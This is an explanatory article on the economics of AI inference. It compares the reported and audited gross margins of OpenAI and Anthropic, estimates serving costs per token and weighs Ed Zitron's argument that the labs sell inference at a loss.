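# Gross margins on inference at OpenAI and Anthropic: the reported figures and the dispute over them

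## What do the reported margins measure, and what are the figures?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American companies that build large language models and sell the use of them. They pay for computing for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request from a person or a program adds to the cost of inference. A company can earn a good margin on every answer it sells and still lose billions if it spends more than that margin on training the next model. People arguing about whether AI "makes money" often don't separate the two costs.

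Both companies meter use in tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Developers and firms pay per token to connect their software to a model through a service called an API. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens the customer sends and $20 per million the model writes. Other customers pay a flat monthly subscription. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, as Bergen (2025) noted in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, but their requests also use computing power. Much of the confusion over OpenAI's margins is about how to count those requests.

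### Three measures

Gross margin, a standard accounting measure, is revenue minus cost of revenue, as a share of revenue. Cost of revenue is what a company books as the direct cost of delivering what it sold. For an AI company, that is mostly inference, plus smaller items such as payment fees and customer support. Companies have some discretion over which costs they count as direct.

OpenAI also uses an internal measure, compute margin, which is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of running models for paying users only. Anthropic prefers a measure it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure, including training.

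A hypothetical company shows how far these measures can diverge. It takes in $100 and spends $30 running models for paying customers, $27 running them for free users, and $10 on other costs of revenue. Its compute margin is 70%, which counts only the $30, while its gross margin is 33%, which counts all $67. If it also spends $93 on compute for training, its total compute bill is $150 and its revenue per compute dollar is 67 cents. If its accountants then treat free users as a way of winning customers and move the $27 from cost of revenue to marketing, its gross margin rises from 33% to 60%, even though its total spending hasn't changed.

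The Information, a technology news site, reported that some AI startups classify part of their inference spending as marketing, citing the coding tool Cursor as an example. This raises their gross margin but leaves their overall loss unchanged. Whether OpenAI does the same matters a good deal for interpreting its accounts.

### OpenAI

The most flattering numbers for OpenAI are its compute margins. In December 2025 The Information put them at roughly 35% in January 2024, about 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. Inference for paying users therefore cost about 65 cents per dollar of revenue in January 2024 and about 30 cents in October 2025. These are past results, but they come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the company's finances. According to Bergen, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters only that the company had not released the figures. Bergen also relayed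 The Information's comparison of the two companies, in which OpenAI had the better compute margin on paid accounts, while Anthropic got more out of its server spending overall.

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Information's article *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. OpenAI had forecast 46% for 2025. The article attributed the miss to cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue.

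Gross margin could have fallen while compute margin rose, but only if the cost of free users and other costs grew much faster than revenue. A second set of figures is now available, and they are inconsistent with this explanation.

In June 2026 Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who argues that AI companies sell inference at a loss, published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). He worked from documents he had seen, and he wrote that the *Financial Times* had independently verified them. The table shows his figures beside those from earlier press reports. The implied margin is calculated by simple division.

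| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin implied by the accounts | 28% | 43% |
| Gross margin reported by The Information | 40% | 33% |

*OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, does the same division and gets about 42% for 2025, treating the whole cost of revenue as inference.

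Free users could explain the ten-point gap for 2025 only if OpenAI changed how it accounted for them between 2024 and 2025, or if The Information's figures for the two years rest on different definitions. If The Information counts the cost of free users' inference and the audited cost of revenue excludes it, the audited gross margin should be higher in both years. It is ten points higher for 2025 but twelve points lower for 2024.

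The amounts don't fit well either. A 33% margin on $13.07 billion of revenue implies a cost of revenue of about $8.8 billion, which is $1.3 billion more than the audited figure. OpenAI's main cloud supplier, Microsoft, received $6.05 billion of the audited cost of revenue, or about four fifths. If the extra $1.3 billion was free usage that OpenAI booked as marketing, much of it should appear in the marketing costs paid to Microsoft, which Zitron puts at $527 million. Other cloud suppliers could account for the difference. So could free usage included in the $10.59 billion of research and development costs paid to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly training.

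The compute margins offer a rough cross-check on the two sets of gross margins. If the midpoint of the figures at either end of each period is close to the year's average, inference for paying users took about 56 cents of each revenue dollar in 2024 and 39 cents in 2025. On the audited accounts, that leaves other cost of revenue at about 15 cents per dollar in 2024 and 18 cents in 2025. On The Information's gross margins, it leaves about 4 cents and 28 cents. The midpoints are crude, but the audited series seems to fit the compute margins better because the remainder is fairly steady. Audited cost of revenue for 2025 would then include roughly $2.4 billion beyond inference for paying users, some of which could well be free usage. The published accounts do not break this amount down, so it remains unknown where OpenAI books the cost of free users. Free users alone probably do not explain the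 gap.

Whether OpenAI's gross margin is rising or falling also depends on which series is used. In *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, 龙 (2026) relays figures for the first quarter of 2026 that The Information took from documents for shareholders: revenue of $5.7 billion and cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, for a gross margin of 39%. 龙 calls this an improvement because the margin was 33% in the same quarter a year earlier. 张 calls it a decline because the audited figure for all of 2025 was higher. Both can be right if the margin rose during 2025 and then fell.

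Reports on later quarters give revenue and losses but no gross margin. 张 puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and the operating loss at $12.3 billion. Third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) relays the adjusted operating loss that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, which was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. This figure excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. The adjusted loss fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. It includes training, marketing and salaries, so a margin on inference can't be calculated from it.

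### Anthropic

Anthropic started from a much worse position. The Information reported that its actual gross margin for 2024 was minus 94%, meaning it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales. In December 2025 the company expected a margin of about 40% for that year, below its earlier goal of 50%. Discussions of Anthropic's valuation also often rely on a forecast that the margin will reach about 77% in 2028.

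Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public, provides much better evidence. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. The compute spending in its headline ratio includes the cost of training new models as well as serving customers, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO*, so a gross margin is hard to extract. Sacra also warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

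That ratio has improved steeply. According to Lorica, Anthropic earned about 40 cents per compute dollar in early 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives both 67 and 69 cents for the last quarter of 2025. The table shows the quarters since then, using figures from Sacra, Tully and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The compute and operating figures for the first quarter are the nine-month totals minus the later quarters.

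| Anthropic, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Share of revenue left after all compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating result, $ billion | −1.7 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

The row for the share left after compute gives a lower bound on the inference margin. If a company earns $2.08 for each dollar of compute, compute takes 48% of revenue (1/2.08) and leaves 52%. At $1.72, compute takes 58% and leaves 42%. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports the same 58% for the third quarter. Some of that compute went to training, so the share of revenue left after inference compute alone must be higher than 52% and 42%. How much higher depends on the split between training and inference. If half of third-quarter compute had gone to training, for instance,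 inference would have taken 29% of revenue and left 71%.

This calculation includes free users of Claude, since the compute line covers everyone, so the floor is a stricter test than OpenAI's compute margin. The floor also helps check estimates made before the filing. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. That would put cost of revenue at roughly $6.5 billion, about $0.9 billion more than the company spent on all its compute, including training. The margin estimate was very likely too low, unless Anthropic had large delivery costs other than compute.

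In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and spent about $7.4 billion on compute, assuming it earned 68 cents per dollar of compute in the fourth quarter. Because compute spending exceeded revenue, the floor on the inference margin is negative, and the true margin could be almost anything. The expected 40% gross margin is possible. That margin implies a cost of revenue of about $2.75 billion, so inference could have been at most about 37% of compute spending.

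OpenAI's revenue per dollar of compute is harder to determine. Its 2025 revenue was about 76 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft, compared with about 62 cents for each dollar Anthropic spent on compute. But the OpenAI figure leaves out payments to all other cloud suppliers, and some of the Microsoft payments may not have been for compute. The figure is too imprecise to refute The Information's report that Anthropic used its servers more efficiently overall.

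The floor excludes spending on anything other than compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan, so about $7.7 billion went on research staff, sales, administration, pay in shares, and some $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Those costs came to 45% of revenue, more than the 42% left after compute, so the company made a small operating loss. Most of them are unrelated to serving requests, but a proper gross margin would also subtract payment fees and customer support if Anthropic doesn't already count them under infrastructure.

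The largest omission is probably the cut that cloud companies take. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their own marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Accounting rules permit this, and it raises the margin. Suppose a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and compute costs $50 (all invented numbers). Anthropic's method gives a margin of 50% after compute. If it booked only the $80 it keeps, the margin would be 37.5%.

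Anthropic blamed the drop from $2.08 to $1.72 on $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. The 42% floor therefore reflects a quarter in which the company was short of capacity and paid extra for it. The higher price lowers the floor whether the chips were used to train models or serve customers.

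Headlines about the prospectus also reported far larger losses, which have no bearing on margins. Sacra reports that $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 includes a $41.55 billion charge of the same kind.

In the week of the filing, Palazzolo put Anthropic's margin at 85% in the headline of a newsletter from The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The headline doesn't specify which costs were deducted or what period the margin covers, so the figure can't be compared with the others.

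## What does it cost to serve a million tokens?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes what it costs to serve a request, so outsiders start from the hardware. They take the hourly price of a machine and estimate how many tokens it produces in that hour:

Cost per million tokens = hourly price of the machine ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Utilisation is the share of the machine's serving capacity that is in use. The hourly price is easy to find because many firms rent out the same Nvidia chips and advertise their rates. Outsiders can't see a lab's throughput or utilisation, and either can change the cost per million tokens by a factor of ten.

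*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how utilisation affects the cost per token on a cloud machine with two Nvidia H100 chips. The machine cost $13.96 an hour and ran Mixtral 8x7B, a freely downloadable model, with answers of about 256 tokens. At one request per second it generated roughly 254 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost $15.25. At 25 requests per second, with the same hourly price, a million tokens cost $0.87.

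### Why the cost per token varies so much

To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters (the numbers produced by training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading them takes the same time for one user as for hundreds, so providers group many users' requests into a batch. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the chip time per token as the larger of two quantities: the time to read the parameters divided by the number of requests in the batch, and the time to do the arithmetic for one token.

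An H100 reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes just under 5 milliseconds to read through a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. Each pass produces one token for every request in the batch. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens would cost $2.69 with only one user. With about 300 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the cost drops to about one cent. Larger batches slow down every request without lowering the cost further.

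That is an ideal figure. In 2024 a leading provider charged about 20 cents per million tokens for a model of this size and ran it at roughly twice the speed this calculation allows. Faster answers cost more to serve because the provider has to use smaller batches or spread the model over more chips.

Reading a prompt is cheaper than writing an answer. The model processes all the input tokens in parallel but writes output one token at a time, and Erdil estimates that chips do only a third to a fifth as much useful work per second while writing. Similarly, Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input.

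Providers can also store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text is sent again. This caching matters most for agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and resend the growing conversation at each one. In *AI Value Capture*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) described the firm's own use of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache. Claude Opus 4.7 had list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but they estimated an average price of only $0.99 per million tokens for this kind of work.

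Long conversations push the cost back up. To generate each new token, the chip also has to read its stored data on the conversation so far, and batching doesn't spread this cost because each user has a separate conversation. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, has to read 36 gigabytes of this data for each new token when the context is 100,000 tokens long. These reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much data per token of context, so the cost also depends on the model's design.

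### DeepSeek's disclosure

DeepSeek, the company behind that model, has published figures that outsiders usually have to guess. Its technical note *Day 6* covers its two main models, V3 and R1, for the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. The company used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 for the day.

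On the revenue side, DeepSeek priced every token as if a customer had paid the full rate for R1, the more expensive model.

| | Tokens, billion | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955. DeepSeek divided this profit by the cost to get its widely quoted "545%". A gross margin divides profit by revenue instead, which gives about 85%.

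Dividing the whole day's cost by the 168 billion output tokens gives about $0.52 per million, but this counts the cost of reading prompts as part of the cost of output. The note also gives the speed of each machine, so the two costs can be separated. A machine costs $16 an hour and writes 14,800 tokens a second, so writing costs about $0.30 per million tokens. It reads 73,700 tokens a second, including cached input, so reading costs about $0.06 per million. At these rates, the day's input and output tokens would cost $87,100 in total, almost exactly the reported bill, so the figures are at least consistent.

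An outside test supports the speeds too. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s and getting 22,300 output tokens per second from each eight-chip machine, at a cost of $0.20 per million. The test used 2,000-token prompts, whereas DeepSeek was serving real users whose conversations averaged about 5,000 tokens.

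The theoretical revenue is the weak part of this calculation. DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and developers got a discount at night. It didn't say how much lower. The service would have needed 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to break even. At a third of the theoretical revenue, its gross margin would have been 54%.

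The margin is less sensitive to costs. Doubling the rent to $4 per chip-hour would still leave a theoretical margin of 69%. DeepSeek also moved machines to research and training at night, and its inference bill excludes those hours. If it had paid for its peak of 278 machines around the clock, the margin would have been 81%. DeepSeek's reported margin also appears to leave out other costs such as research and development, as Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) pointed out.

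How well DeepSeek's figures apply to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the size of their models, which both companies keep secret. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that this design needs very large numbers of simultaneous users to become cheap, because different requests use different parts of the model. The big American labs have those users. If one of their models cost ten times as much to run as DeepSeek's, output would cost about $5 per million tokens, including the cost of processing prompts. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. DeepSeek's figures therefore make a high margin on paid American tokens quite plausible, but they can't establish one, and they don't show how much free use those labs provide.

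### Estimates for larger models

Erdil applied the same reasoning to several models, choosing the speed that customers seem to want for each, and estimated the cost per million tokens at $0.27 for Llama 3 70B, $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3, $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B and $4.53 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The GPT-4 estimate is the least certain because OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek is more than three times the $0.30 calculated from the company's own data. Speed probably explains most of the gap. Erdil assumed 116 tokens per second for each user, while DeepSeek served its users at 20 to 22. Storing the model's parameters at lower precision also reduces the cost. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts Erdil's estimate for Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23.

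Software can change the result even more. Nishball and colleagues report that in one test a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, ran a DeepSeek model at about 1,000 tokens per second without three software improvements and about 14,000 with all three. An analyst who knows the exact chip and its rent, but not the software, could still misjudge the cost per token by a factor of about 14.

*Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook analyst note, estimates that current frontier models cost $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At Opus 4.8's price of $25, the midpoint gives a margin of 72% on output. But in SemiAnalysis's agent work, which has 300 input tokens for each output token and a 90% cache rate, output would bring in only about 8% of the revenue at Opus prices. The margin on such work depends mainly on the cost of reading and storing input, which Rolfes's estimate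 leaves out.

SemiAnalysis estimates the margin for Anthropic as a whole. Nishball and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the gross margin on Anthropic's inference infrastructure had risen from 38% to over 70% within the year. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) say that SemiAnalysis models Anthropic's finances by product, price tier and type of customer, and that figures in the *Wall Street Journal* later confirmed the model's accuracy. In a commentary of the same title, the economist DeLong (2026) relays a caveat from AI newsletters that some of SemiAnalysis's related work is based on conversations with vendors and card-spending data, not audited statements.

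Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, has also given a simpler calculation, which the venture capitalist Tunguz quotes. Patel says computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of power, and Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. Compute then takes 20% to 30% of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 70% to 80%. Podcast Digest's *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens* reports that Patel regards a margin of about 72% as a minimum, because some of the added capacity went to research.

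That split between research and serving affects the estimate most, and Anthropic's prospectus allows a partial check. At a 70% margin, inference takes no more than 30% of revenue, which would have been about 41% of Anthropic's total compute spending in the first quarter of 2026, 62% in the second and 52% in the third. The second-quarter margin would have been 61% if inference took 80% of compute spending, and 81% if it took 40%. SemiAnalysis's figure is plausible for the second and third quarters, but it holds for the first only if Anthropic spent well over half its compute budget on things other than serving customers.

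OpenAI's serving costs are even harder to estimate from outside. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho analyzed GPT-5's economics for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (January 2026). By early March they had raised their estimate of the model's inference costs, after new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. They also removed the cost of serving free users from their estimate of sales and marketing. That cost makes OpenAI's gross margin so hard to interpret.

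### How long the chips last

All these estimates take the hourly rent as given, but the chip's owner has to earn back its price. Depreciation spreads that price over the years the owner expects the chip to be useful. A $40,000 chip costs about $0.76 an hour over six years (52,560 hours) and $1.52 over three. Power, buildings and financing add to that cost, and the hours when the chip is rented also have to cover the hours when it isn't.

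In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big cloud companies of depreciating their equipment over too many years. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google depreciated servers and related equipment over three to five years in 2020, but had since extended that to between five and six. Burry argued that AI chips become obsolete in two or three. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Oracle's reported profits would be 26.9% too high.

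Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, in which, Dubach recounts, it argued that customers were still making heavy use of its A100 chips from 2020. Nvidia has an obvious interest in buyers believing this, but the argument is reasonable, because an old chip is still worth renting out after a better one arrives, as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep.

Rental prices in 2026 mostly count against Burry's argument. Nishball and colleagues found that by May, the rent on one-year H100 contracts had risen 40% from its low in October 2025. Data from the trading platform Ornn, cited in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), show the H100 renting for $3.28 an hour in September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Prices fluctuate a lot and vary by source. In one week of October, the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while the transaction price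 was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even $2.74 for a four-year-old design is well above the $1.52 an hour that would pay off a $40,000 chip in three years.

But these prices come from a shortage. 정 attributes the rise to firms that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips and turned to the H100 instead. Nishball and colleagues put the newer GB300 system's throughput per chip at about 17 times the H100's in the best configurations, and its total cost of ownership at only about 70% more. The similar B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A customer who could get a GB300 at that price should pay no more than about $0.64 an hour for an H100 to do the same work, which is less than the six-year depreciation charge.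 The gap will be smaller for other work, and Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for freely downloadable models can keep older chips useful. But Burry could still be right about chips bought now, if supply catches up with demand before they have paid for themselves.

When a lab rents its chips, overestimating their lifespan reduces the cloud company's profits first. DeLong notes that much of the equipment behind Claude is on Amazon's books. The lab's own costs change when it renews its contracts, and they could rise or fall. Rents should rise if chips break down early, because capacity shrinks. If chips lose value because better ones have arrived, the owner takes the loss and the lab can rent cheaper capacity. But a lab halfway through a five-year contract would have to keep paying the old rate while its competitors moved to newer chips.

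A lab records depreciation directly when it owns its chips, and some leases have a similar effect. Rolfes reports that Anthropic raised $34.5 billion in June 2026 to pay for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. If Anthropic spent all of it on chips it owned, depreciation would be about $1.4 billion a quarter over six years, or $2.9 billion over three. The difference is about 8% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If the company had been using six years, switching to three would lower the share of revenue left after compute from 42% to about 34%.

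## Is inference sold at a loss, as Ed Zitron argues?

Ed Zitron, who obtained the documents behind much of what the public knows about the labs' cloud bills, disputes that the labs earn a margin on the tokens they sell. A conventional software company pays little to serve an extra customer, so its revenue grows faster than its costs. An AI company pays for computing on every request, and Zitron argues that its costs therefore rise in line with its revenue. In *How to argue with an AI booster*, from his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he adds that inference has become more expensive because newer models use more tokens.

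Zitron also thinks the reported margins leave out costs. Labs can count free or subsidised use as marketing, and they book training as research even though they must keep training new models to retain customers. He doubts that they could pass these costs on to customers. In late 2025 he guessed that Anthropic would need to raise its prices by about 100%, and he didn't think customers would pay that. Many of those customers lose money. *AI's Circular Psychosis*, published in Where's Your Ed At, cites a report that the coding tool Cursor was spending all its revenue on Anthropic's models in August 2025.

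Zitron has often gone further. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, published in June 2026, quotes him saying on a podcast in November 2025 that OpenAI's inference alone cost two or three times its revenue. The article explains that this matters because growth increases losses if customers pay less than they cost to serve, whereas enough growth can eventually cover training and everything else if they pay more.

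A company's total loss doesn't show which of these is true, which was a problem for an early version of Zitron's argument. In *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, he added $3 billion for training models to $2 billion for running them, and concluded that compute cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue. A commenter on the copy on the forum LessWrong pointed out that, on these figures, running the models cost less than customers paid.

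### Anthropic's Amazon bills

In late 2025 Zitron published Anthropic's monthly payments to Amazon's cloud service in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. They totalled $1.36 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. He estimated Anthropic's monthly revenue by dividing the annualised figures in press reports by twelve. The table shows every second month.

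| 2025 | Amazon bill, $ million | Estimated revenue, $ million | Bill as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 188.5 | 83 | 227% |
| March | 240.3 | 166 | 145% |
| May | 286.7 | 250 | 115% |
| July | 323.2 | 416 | 78% |
| September | 518.9 | 583 | 89% |

Anthropic's prospectus supports these numbers well. Zitron's estimates add up to about $2.55 billion of revenue for the nine months, and Sacra gives the official figure as $2.545 billion. Amazon accounted for about 61% of the $4.381 billion total compute and infrastructure expense. Zitron had no data on Anthropic's other main supplier, Google, but said he would be shocked if that bill was less than half of Amazon's. The prospectus leaves $1.7 billion for all suppliers other than Amazon, or about 65% of the Amazon bill.

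The bills are much weaker evidence about inference. They cover everything Anthropic bought from Amazon, including storage and the computing it used for training, and Zitron wrote that he couldn't separate training from inference. Inference alone cost more than revenue only if it took at least 58% of all compute spending. If Anthropic achieved the 40% gross margin it expected for 2025, inference took no more than about 35%, and the bills are compatible with either figure.

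For 2024, though, Zitron was right about Anthropic: with a gross margin of minus 94%, it did sell at a loss.

Zitron's claim that costs rise in line with revenue fits his own data only loosely. Between January and September 2025 the monthly Amazon bill rose by $330 million and estimated revenue by $500 million, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 66 cents of extra Amazon spending. A company whose costs rise by 66 cents for each new dollar of revenue gets closer to profit as it grows, even if the relationship is perfectly linear. Individual months are too noisy to show much. In July the bill rose by only $1.8 million while estimated revenue rose by $83 million, and in August the bill rose by $60.5 million while estimated revenue didn't change.

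The prospectus gives the figures needed to repeat this calculation for all suppliers. From the first nine months of 2025 to the first nine months of 2026, compute expense rose by $14.4 billion and revenue by $30.7 billion, or 47 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The latest quarter is more favourable to Zitron, because compute expense rose by about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That figure includes training and unusually expensive capacity, but if it persisted, Anthropic would have little left from new sales to pay for anything else.

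### OpenAI's Microsoft bills

A few weeks after the Anthropic article, Zitron reported OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. Unlike the Amazon bills, these figures covered only inference. Quarterly spending rose from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By his figures, OpenAI spent $5.02 billion in the first half of 2025, more than the $4.3 billion in revenue that The Information had reported for the same period.

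Zitron discussed the data with a *Financial Times* reporter before publishing, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. This is weaker support than the newspaper's later verification of the audited accounts. According to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, TechCrunch also reported on leaked documents, but neither company had officially confirmed the figures.

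The documents also listed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under an agreement to share 20% of its revenue. Zitron multiplied these payments by five to calculate OpenAI's minimum revenue, which came to $2.47 billion for 2024 and $4.33 billion for the first nine months of 2025. He wrote that he couldn't see how OpenAI would reach its projected $13 billion for 2025.

The audited figure was $13.07 billion. If the $4.33 billion had been close to correct, OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, but it made only $5.7 billion the following quarter. The discrepancy may arise because Microsoft also owes OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. If the payments in the documents were net of that money, multiplying them by five would understate OpenAI's revenue.

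The inference spending figures are harder to reconcile. Zitron's documents show $8.67 billion for nine months of 2025, while the audited accounts put OpenAI's cost of revenue at $7.5 billion for the whole year, of which $6.05 billion went to Microsoft. The 2024 figures conflict in the same way. Either the leaked figures are wrong or OpenAI booked a large part of its Azure inference spending outside cost of revenue.

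If OpenAI's Azure inference spending was no higher in the fourth quarter than in the third, it came to $12.3 billion for 2025, or 94% of revenue. Adding the part of the audited cost of revenue that went to other suppliers brings the total to about 105%. If all the Azure inference spending went to serving users, OpenAI lost a little on serving its users as a whole, including those who paid nothing. This is the strongest support for Zitron's position in any of the documents, though the total is still far below two or three times revenue.

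But it would also mean that OpenAI booked more than $5 billion of the cost of serving users as research, and that its auditors accepted this. More likely, much of the Azure inference really was research. Labs run their models in large volumes to test them and to generate answers for further training, and a cloud supplier could well bill that work as inference. The audited accounts are also consistent with an earlier report in The Information, which Zitron had disputed. It put cost of revenue at $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025, which implies a margin of 42%, and the audited margin for the year was 43%.

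Obsolete treats the audited accounts as proof that OpenAI makes far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve, even though ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and only 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026. That conclusion is too strong while the Azure figures remain unexplained, but the accounts do shift the burden of proof onto Zitron.

The most testable objection readers raised in Obsolete's comments was that OpenAI hides subsidised use in sales and marketing. Counting all sales and marketing spending as inference would cut the 2025 gross margin from 43% to about minus 1%, but counting only the $527 million paid to Microsoft would leave it at 39%. The same discussion quotes an April 2026 report from The Information that OpenAI includes free users' inference in its cost of revenue by default, while Anthropic lists it separately under operating expenses. If OpenAI's auditors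 followed that practice, the 43% margin already accounts for the cost of free users' inference.

The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, from April 2026, quotes Zitron betting, without proof, that OpenAI counted free tokens as revenue and then as marketing spending. The magazine replied that reporting revenue this way would be a crime. Nothing in the audited figures Zitron later published supports his theory.

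An independent estimate by Sevilla and colleagues falls between the two sides. They estimate that OpenAI's gross margin was about 30%, with a range of 25% to 45%, while GPT-5 was its main model. After sales, administration and other non-research costs, they estimate an operating margin of about minus 5%, before deducting Microsoft's share of revenue. So OpenAI could have earned money on inference and still had nothing left for training.

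### The SpaceX discount

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million for the second quarter. Zitron's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026), published the next day, argued that the profit came from a temporary discount on computing capacity and that costs would soon return to their earlier level relative to revenue. Anthropic had just agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX. Quartz (2026), citing SpaceX's share filing, reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

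The size of the discount isn't public, but it can't have been more than $2.5 billion, SpaceX's full rate for the two months. Anthropic's actual second-quarter operating profit was $974 million. A 39% discount would account for all of that, so Zitron may well be right about the profit.

A SpaceX discount could not have hidden a loss on inference. Adding the full $2.5 billion back to second-quarter compute costs raises them from 48% of revenue to about 70%, which would still leave about 30% of revenue after all compute, including training.

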